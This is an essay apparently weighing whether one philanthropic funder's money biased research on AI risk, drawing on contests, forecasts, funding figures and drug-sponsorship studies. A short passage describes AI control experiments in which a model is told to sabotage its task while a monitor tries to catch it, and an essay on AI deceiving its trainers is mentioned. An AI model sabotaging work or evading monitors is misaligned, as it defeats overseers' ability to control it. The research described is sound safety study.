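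The theory is hard to test because agreeing with Open Philanthropy and finding less risk than it did would both confirm it. Yudkowsky accepted part of the objection, saying he should move somewhat toward thinking that the superforecasters had honestly been even worse at forecasting AI than Open Philanthropy was.

The former CHAI researcher recalled asking someone from Open Philanthropy, while at CHAI, for their opinion on a question. The person declined to give it because they did not want grantees to adopt it. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that the group was far too opinionated to copy anyone. This is one remembered conversation, and withholding an opinion could have only a limited effect when Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were public. The researcher agreed that some communities had deferred to Open Philanthropy, but thought they did so more because of its reputation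 for good thinking than because of its money.

Another commenter said that Open Philanthropy's published report on a grant to MIRI described a choice of anywhere between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and that Open Philanthropy picked the lower figure for signalling reasons. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. If the account of the grant is accurate, Open Philanthropy gave money to people far more alarmed than itself but kept its distance from them, which a funder that simply wanted alarming research would have had no reason to do.

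Other researchers have described a fear of funders that has little to do with whether the risk is high or low. In late 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper that criticised the methods of the existential risk field and argued that the field should be more democratic. Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately warned them that they could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised central figures in effective altruism. She said that some people had tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared offending funders, and that it had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers.

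She and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified. She did not describe any threat from Open Philanthropy itself or any grant that anyone had lost. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, replied that he was keen to fund serious criticism of the movement's ideas and asked anyone who wanted to write it to contact him.

Cremer's account resembles that of the researcher who told Politico anonymously that Washington had skipped the question of whether there was a risk at all. Yudkowsky, who thinks the field worries too little, also believes that researchers adapt to the funder. Given how different these complaints are, it is more likely that depending on one large donor makes researchers cautious than that this caution always pushes their conclusions the same way.

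### The six winning essays

Yudkowsky's best evidence is the AI Worldviews Contest, which Open Philanthropy ran in 2023 to find considerations that could change its views on timelines and risk. Schukraft announced six winners, who shared $225,000 and all argued for lower risk or later AI.

Two essays won first prizes of $50,000 each. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued from interest rates that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and Quintin Pope denied that human evolution is evidence for a sudden, dangerous leap in AI's abilities. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI has less than a 1% chance of learning to deceive its trainers by default. Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for estimating the risk from how often comparable events have happened. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won third prizes of $25,000 each. Cohen thought AI that learns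 by imitating people was probably safe, and Bates argued that a different treatment of uncertainty made the risk look smaller.

Yudkowsky said that this outcome was predictable from the way such organisations behave. The other reading is that Open Philanthropy paid for the best arguments against its own position. In the comments under Open Philanthropy's announcement, Schukraft wrote that the judges had looked for the best challenges to the organisation's worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. He added that the essays had not changed the judges' views much.

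His explanation assumes that a challenge would come from the sceptical side, which is what Yudkowsky complains about. The panel's members gave AGI by 2043 a probability of between about 10% and 45%, and if AGI arrived by 2070, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe between about 5% and 50%. An essay that made a good case for 90% on either question would also have challenged all of their estimates. Marius Hobbhahn entered a critique of Cotra's model that argued for shorter timelines, and it did not win.

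How suspicious six reassuring winners look depends on what the other 129 entries argued. If half of all entries were reassuring and the judges ignored which side an entry took, the chance of six reassuring winners was about 1.6% (0.5⁶). If 80% were reassuring, the chance was about 26%. People who thought Open Philanthropy worried too much had an obvious reason to enter, so the true share may be closer to 80% than to half, but nobody seems to have published a count.

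Commenters also disputed the quality of the winning essays. Several thought the essay about interest rates was weak, because investors had plainly not been thinking about AGI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had written a rebuttal but had not thought to enter it. Another commenter objected to how Bates combined his probabilities and said that an ordinary average would have given 9.7%. Poor winning essays would fit a preference for reassurance. But Schukraft had said that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that another panel might reasonably have chosen differently.

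Some readers took the prizes as a signal anyway. One was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be deciding the problem was less urgent just as it became most urgent. Schukraft had warned other researchers against treating the winners as a guide to the organisation's tastes, but the $225,000 in prize money probably influenced them more than the warning did.

Both readings count against the charge that the money paid for alarm. The judges knew what the essays concluded when they awarded the money, and Open Philanthropy knew what the XPT had found when it gave FRI a separate prize for it. Both awards rewarded a reassuring answer.

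### What people wrote down and what they remember

The public statements that Open Philanthropy's leaders made about timelines before ChatGPT mostly support Yudkowsky. Karnofsky's median of 2060 was even later than Cotra's, and he said in the Cold Takes post *Where AI forecasting stands today* that he had based his conclusion on technical reports, many of them from Open Philanthropy.

The documents support Yudkowsky less on risk. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* includes a passage from August 2022 in which Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who thought the odds of an AI takeover were "under 10% or over 90%". Carlsmith had raised his estimate above 10% that May, and Cotra brought her median forward to 2040 the same year. Yudkowsky objected that "takeover" might include harmless outcomes, but another commenter thought Karnofsky had clearly meant something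 catastrophic. Karnofsky indicated that the range reflected his view for most of the period. He directed the funder's AI strategy, so his statement comes close to the evidence Yudkowsky had asked for, at least on risk.

The staff's private beliefs are harder to establish and may have differed from what they published. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but did not want this known, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If that account is right, the published record made AI look further away than some insiders thought. This would support Yudkowsky's complaint about what Open Philanthropy promoted but weaken his claim about what it believed.

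In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser says that Open Philanthropy has no single institutional view, and that his own view since 2010 has been far more pessimistic than 10%. But he calls this his "inside view", which usually means what a person's own reasoning suggests before accounting for other people's opinions, so he may have acted on a lower number.

In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, MacAskill said he had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher, answered Yudkowsky's criticism of "Oxford EA" in the same thread. Ord still had the results of a 2017 exercise in which he and seven colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve of when they expected AGI. Their individual median dates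 ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. These curves are better evidence than a memory because the participants drew them at the time, without seeing one another's. They refute the claim about Oxford more convincingly than anything in the thread refutes the claim about Open Philanthropy.

Motives are even harder to establish. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, had seen the Cotra and Carlsmith reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth and let other people argue with the reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed that the people at Open Philanthropy were earnest, but thought they had ended up with self-serving beliefs anyway because they did not realise how hard it is to form an opinion about AI without being influenced by what pleases one's funders and friends. No document could show this about a particular person, and it could be true of people on every side, including those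 whose friends expect the worst.

The charge also assumes that the estimates were wrong. The commenter titotal pointed out that nobody yet knows whether they were, since neither AGI nor ruin has happened. Matthew Barnett noted that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software able to speed up the world economy's growth tenfold, to between 20% and 30% a year. He still considered 2050 a reasonable median for that, though his own was about 2045. Yudkowsky has been less precise about dates, but in 2017 he made a not very serious bet, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. One commenter, who saw a 55% chance that AI capable of killing everyone would arrive by 2037, judged Yudkowsky's forecast to be only very mildly ahead of Cotra's.

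## How representative the cases are

The table compares thirteen works or groups of works that people could cite as reassuring and that had some tie to Open Philanthropy. It leaves out the trial of novices in a laboratory and METR's trial of programmers because neither team names Open Philanthropy among its funders.

| Case | Funding tie | Money before the result? | Funder's control | Against the funder's view? | How it has aged |
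|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Prize, and a grant to FRI before publication | Not before the forecasts | None known | Yes | Too low on AI progress; risk untested |
| FRI's adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Project grant | Yes | Suggested people and reading | Yes, for the sceptics | Key questions resolve by 2030 |
| FRI's expert panel, 2025–26 | Project grant | Yes | Approved the general topic | Yes, by 2026 | Already too slow on software |
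| Carlsmith's 5%, 2021 | Staff work | Yes | Employer; colleagues commented | No | He raised it above 10% |
| Good Judgment panel, 2022–23 | Contract | Not before the first forecasts | Questions based on its employee's report | Yes | Untested |
| Cotra's and Davidson's dates, 2020–21 | Staff work | Yes | Employer | No | Probably too late |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Project funding | Yes | None known | Unclear | Far too low within a year |
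| Epoch's tempering newsletters, 2025 | General support | Yes | None known, though Cotra and Davidson are on the board | Partly | Mostly untested |
| CSET's *AI and Compute*, 2022 | General support | Yes | None known | No | Right about compute, too pessimistic about progress |
| RAND's mock attacks, 2024 | General support, with no proven link to the study | Yes | None known | No | The models are long out of date |
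| Thorstad's papers, from 2022 | General support | Yes | None known | Yes | Still in dispute |
| Grace and Hadshar, 2022–23 | General support | Yes | None known | Mostly no | Weaker now that companies sell AI agents |
| Worldviews essays, 2023 | Prize | No | Picked the winners | Yes | Mostly untested |

A result counts most against the alarm charge if it was funded in advance and contradicted what the funder believed. Only three of the thirteen cases meet both conditions, and two of those have complications. FRI chose the sceptics in its adversarial collaboration for their low estimates, so the low numbers were part of the design.

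FRI's expert panel contradicts the funder partly because the funder has changed its mind. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking writes that transformative AI may arrive soon and that people who took short timelines seriously look "increasingly correct". The panel's median expert still expects AGI in 2050, though under a demanding definition of AGI. Thorstad's papers are therefore the clearest example of funded research that disagrees with the funder.

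None of the thirteen cases offers evidence that Open Philanthropy changed a number or blocked a publication. Where it had influence, it shaped the questions and reading lists beforehand or chose whom to reward afterward. The authors differed most in how much they depended on it. Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson drew salaries from Open Philanthropy, while the essay winners wrote without knowing whether they would win anything.

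### Why more examples would not settle the question

Suppose Open Philanthropy had funded 100 pieces of AI research, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting low risk. The chance that at least one would report low risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be almost exactly 100%. Someone looking for a reassuring example will therefore almost certainly find one, whether the research leans heavily toward alarm or not at all. The example refutes the claim that all funded work is alarmist, but it is almost no evidence about whether funded work leans that way.

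The weight of the thirteen examples depends on how many works they came from. They would make up 13% of 100 works but only 1.3% of 1,000, and nobody knows the actual total. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* counts more than 2,600 grants by the funder across all its causes. Most are unrelated to AI, but a single grant to an organisation like CSET can pay for dozens of publications.

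The examples are also a biased sample, because people collected them for being reassuring. Weiss-Blatt's map of organisations that work on existential risk is biased in the other direction, since it starts from groups that are already worried. A critic could find alarming examples from the same grantees. FRI published the biologists' worries about AI and epidemics, and RAND published Brent and McKelvey's warning about biological weapons.

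Counting a grantee's output over a period, as with Epoch's newsletters and CSET's publications, reduces this problem. But those two grantees produce data and policy analysis, so they may not resemble the others.

### What drug research has found about sponsors

People in medicine have had a version of this argument for decades, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies of the industry's influence since the mid-1990s. A typical study groups the trials of a class of drugs by who paid for them and compares the outcomes.

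The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 such papers, which compared more than 8,000 trials. Each risk ratio below is the rate of an outcome in company-funded studies divided by its rate in other studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
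| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | – |

If 50 in 100 independently funded studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 in 100 company-funded studies would, leaving 36 with unfavourable results. A drug company could therefore publish a long, accurate list of trials in which its products failed, even if its funding biased results overall. Similarly, the reassuring research that Open Philanthropy's defenders list does not rule out a funding bias.

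The usual checks of a study's methods didn't explain the difference. Cochrane found company-funded trials no worse than others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received the treatment). So the care that went into Carlsmith's report or FRI's surveys does not show that they are free of bias.

The last row of the table shows that company-funded studies were more likely to draw conclusions that didn't match their own results. Similarly, in AI research, Carlsmith and Hadshar both described fairly modest findings in worried terms. Neither was wrong to do so, but their findings and their tone would put these works in different classes, so a study of AI research should record the two separately.

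In medical research, the details of the funding also seem to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that, among highly cited trials with industry money, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The difference might reflect the companies' control, or companies might pay the whole cost when they expect a drug to work.

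Most writing about AI risk is more like a review article than a trial, because the author weighs other people's evidence. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compared reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable results, compared with one of the 23 others. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only four industry reviews, but the difference suggests that a sponsor's interests may matter more where authors have more room for judgement.

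A sponsor's interests also don't always predict the results of the research it funds. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. The studies without industry funding reported larger benefits than those with it. The industry-funded studies were still somewhat more likely to end with a favourable conclusion (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though chance could explain that difference.

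### How to run the test on AI research

A researcher could draw grants at random from the funder's grants database, weighted by dollar amount, then pick one output at random from each grant drawn. The $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, would then count about a thousand times as much as FRI's $150,000 adversarial collaboration, rather than equally. An unweighted sample would still be useful for finding out what a typical funded project concludes.

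Someone else would then remove the authors' names and acknowledgements. At least two raters who did not know who had paid for the work would read each output and record whether it gave a reason to raise or lower estimates of risk, timelines or pace, or didn't address them. They would do the same for work on the same questions with other funding. If half of the comparison group were alarming, and the funder's money had an effect as large as the 1.34 in the drug studies, the researcher would need about 130 outputs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

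Neither Weiss-Blatt's map nor the defenders' list of cases is a test of this kind, and such a test would be harder to do here than in medicine for several reasons.

- **The grants database is incomplete.** Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, added a second analysis after a commenter noted that the database might be missing as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Some of those grants will never appear in it. Staff reports aren't grants at all, and Steinhardt's money seems to have gone straight to the forecasting platform.
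- **Research on AI often doesn't say who paid.** Most reports of clinical trials do. RAND's study of mock attackers, METR's trial of programmers and Hadshar's review all name no specific funder. Grants can also pass through other organisations. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support* records one to a group of that name for research on machine learning trends led by Sevilla, so a search for grants to Epoch, which he now directs, would miss it.
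- **A drug company's interest is obvious and this funder's is not.** Weiss-Blatt thinks it wants alarm, and Yudkowsky thinks it wanted moderate reassurance. The raters could avoid taking sides by recording each estimate, so that the researcher could later measure how far it was from what the funder's leaders were saying when the work began.
- **Independent work on the same questions is scarce.** One funder supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and people with other funding may belong to the same circle. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, mention a criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture", which they trace partly to the online community around Yudkowsky's writings. If both groups share the same assumptions, comparing them would hide a bias that they have in common.

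Even a clear difference between the groups would not show whether selection or a wish to please the funder caused it. Comparing the same people's estimates before and after their first grant would help distinguish the two. If their estimates already differed from other researchers' before the grant and did not change afterward, selection would be the more likely explanation.

Comparing funded researchers with everyone else would also leave open which group was right, whereas in medicine, later trials and patients' records can eventually show whether a drug works. If funded researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and everyone else put it at 1%, the gap would be evidence that the funding leaned toward higher estimates, but the funder could have picked the researchers who understood the problem best.

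### The cases' share of the money

Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing extreme risks from AI at $330 million by 2023. Adding Coefficient Giving's figures of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 gives a rough total of $849 million. The later figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding but seem to leave out much of the policy work, so the real total is probably higher and the shares given below are probably slightly too high.

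| What counts as money for the cases | Amount to the end of 2025 | Compared with $849 million |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, contracts and prizes for particular works | $1.8 million | 0.2% |
| The above, plus general support for FRI, Epoch, GPI and AI Impacts | $59 million | 7% |
| The above, plus CSET | $161 million | 19% |

The first row consists of FRI's two AI projects, the Good Judgment contract, the essay prizes and the prize for the XPT. The table leaves out RAND, because nothing links the money to its study, and the salaries of Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson, which are not public. It also combines grants from different budgets. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) lists FRI's latest general support under forecasting rather than AI, and GPI's money probably came from outside the AI programme too. Without the general support for FRI and GPI, the 7% falls to 3% and the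 19% to 15%.

The 0.2% figure is too low as a measure of what the funder spent on reassuring research, because general support also paid for the time of people like Thorstad and Grace. The 19% figure is far too high, because it includes every CSET report on Chinese chipmakers and every Epoch chart of rising revenue. Both figures are calculated correctly, so critics of the funder could quote the lower one and defenders the higher one without making an arithmetic error.

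The weighting also matters because CSET received $101.9 million, nearly a third of the $330 million that the funder had given by 2023. A sample of that period's grants weighted by dollars would select CSET about three times in ten, and most of what the raters read there would have nothing to do with catastrophe. Such a test might therefore find surprisingly little alarm, mainly because of one large grantee.

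Ten of the thirteen cases date from 2023 or before, when the AI programme was much smaller. Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, after committing $352 million in August alone. If it does, this year's commitments will exceed the $849 million total, and researchers have not yet produced most of the work that money will fund. Coefficient Giving also set up a team in 2025 to plan for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. The older cases are poor evidence of what a funder with that outlook will support, although its other AI teams still hedge across different timelines.

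### What the rest of the money buys

Much of Open Philanthropy's AI funding goes to work that doesn't estimate the danger. A small share for research that reported low risk or long timelines would suggest bias only if the rest of the money went to research that exaggerated the danger.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) shows how someone might begin to sort it. Its author spent a few hours classifying grants from the public database, mostly by their names, and warns that there are definitely errors. The post counted $28 million for technical safety in 2024, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Without these, technical funding had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million. (The total is far below the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now gives for 2024, partly because that figure also covers security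 and fieldbuilding.)

This classification is informative even though it is by topic and not by conclusion. The funder has to pay for a test of what AI can do before it finds out whether the test will show that a model is dangerous or harmless. But the tests it wants tend to concern dangerous abilities, so they still ask what a worried person would ask. The post's author complained instead that all these evaluations would show when frightening systems had arrived but do nothing to stop them.

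Other technical work is premised on the risk but doesn't measure it. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving recently awarded more than $70 million over two years, is known for research on AI control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. An experiment might instruct a model to sabotage its task and measure how often a monitor catches it. This shows how well the monitor works, but not how likely a model is to attempt sabotage without being instructed to. Blind raters would have to mark such a paper as neither raising nor lowering the estimate of risk, although hardly anyone would do the research unless they thought the risk was real.

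A hundred papers like this could make the danger seem better established than it is, simply because so many clever people are working on it. The funder's money would then have influenced opinion, perhaps significantly, even if no individual paper exaggerated the danger.

Training is another large use of the money. Campos and Schiff list courses for young researchers, conferences, fellowships, internships and support for independent researchers. Kairos, which recruits and trains people for the field, has announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. New researchers take time to produce findings, so a study of research outputs would detect the effects of this funding only years later, if at all. If the funder does select for people who are already worried about AI, that selection would matter most in training.

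The policy money pays for research, advice and careers. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes scholarships and career advice for people who want to improve the outcome of transformative AI, and training and advice for governments through CSET and the Wilson Center, another Washington research institute. Some of the people Open Philanthropy supported, such as the Horizon fellows, went on to work in government offices. Their influence there comes through memos and conversations that no rater could collect.

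Spending on media is easier to see, but its connection to AI is not always clear. Longterm Wiki lists three grants from 2021 to 2023, totaling $7.3 million, to Kurzgesagt, which makes popular science videos. The grant titles mention video production and translation but not AI. Exaggeration may be most likely in journalism and advocacy, because they aim to persuade people, and a test limited to research papers would leave them out.

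### Who paid for the most prominent warnings

Two of the best-known alarming works about AI, both from 2025, got most of their visible funding from donors other than Open Philanthropy. This may be evidence that Open Philanthropy's money is not the main source of alarm about AI.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AGI might arrive, came out in April 2025 and drew about a million visitors to its website. The team behind the scenario reported that September, in Manifund's *AI Futures Project* (2025), that it had recently received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. This money came after publication, so it shows who rewarded the team but not who paid for the writing. A critic would also want to know who the private donors were.

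Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. MIRI, where both men work, says its efforts that year centred on the book. It sought $6 million in its first fundraiser for six years, with up to $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (MIRI 2025). After so long without a public fundraiser, MIRI must have relied partly on earlier gifts. Open Philanthropy had been one of its supporters, so some of that money may have helped keep MIRI going while the two men wrote, though Open Philanthropy gave it years before anyone planned the book.

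Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, may have donated to MIRI after it had published one of the most alarming books on AI risk. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* thanks an anonymous donor and "Dustin", presumably Moskovitz. A personal gift isn't a Coefficient Giving grant, and it can't have influenced a book that had already been published. But it would weaken the argument that Moskovitz's money doesn't go to people who expect the worst.

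These two works also complicate the proposed test. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports some of the people most worried about AI, and Campos and Schiff describe the circle that grew up around Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy as less pessimistic than MIRI. Open Philanthropy's research might therefore look reassuring next to research funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though it would probably look alarming next to work by government-funded academic economists. A researcher could get either answer by choosing the comparison group, so they would have to name it before seeing the results.

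### Superforecasters with and without the funder's money

Superforecasters come closest to a natural comparison, since Open Philanthropy paid for some of their AI forecasts but not others. It paid for Good Judgment's panel, whose 21 reviewers and forecasters gave a median of 1% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The XPT's superforecasters, whose tournament it didn't fund, gave 0.38% for extinction by AI by 2100. The paid estimate is more than two and a half times the unpaid one, as someone who believed the alarm charge would predict.

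The ratio means little because the questions differ so much. Like Carlsmith's estimate, the panel's covers outcomes besides extinction, but it covers fewer years and only AI that seeks power, and nobody knows the net effect of these differences. The panel's answers also varied with how the question was asked, by more than the difference between the two groups.

The timing also casts doubt on the funding explanation. Before Open Philanthropy took over the project, the reviewers' first median was 0.3%, slightly below the XPT's figure. By the time the median reached 1%, the funder had changed, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also come out, and the reviewers had debated the questions with other superforecasters. The original sponsor, the FTX Future Fund, had also supported AI safety work, so the first forecasts were also funded by an organization worried about AI risk.

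The sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, were paid for their forecasts and gave a lower figure, 0.12%. Because of how FRI chose them, they can't be treated as representative of paid superforecasters in general.

A small experiment could remove most of these difficulties. FRI has already randomised how it words questions about extinction. It could also ask a few hundred forecasters the same question and tell a random half of them, truthfully, that Coefficient Giving was paying. Similar answers from both halves would be good evidence that forecasters don't adjust their forecasts to please this funder, though they would not show whether the funder prefers to hire forecasters who are already worried.
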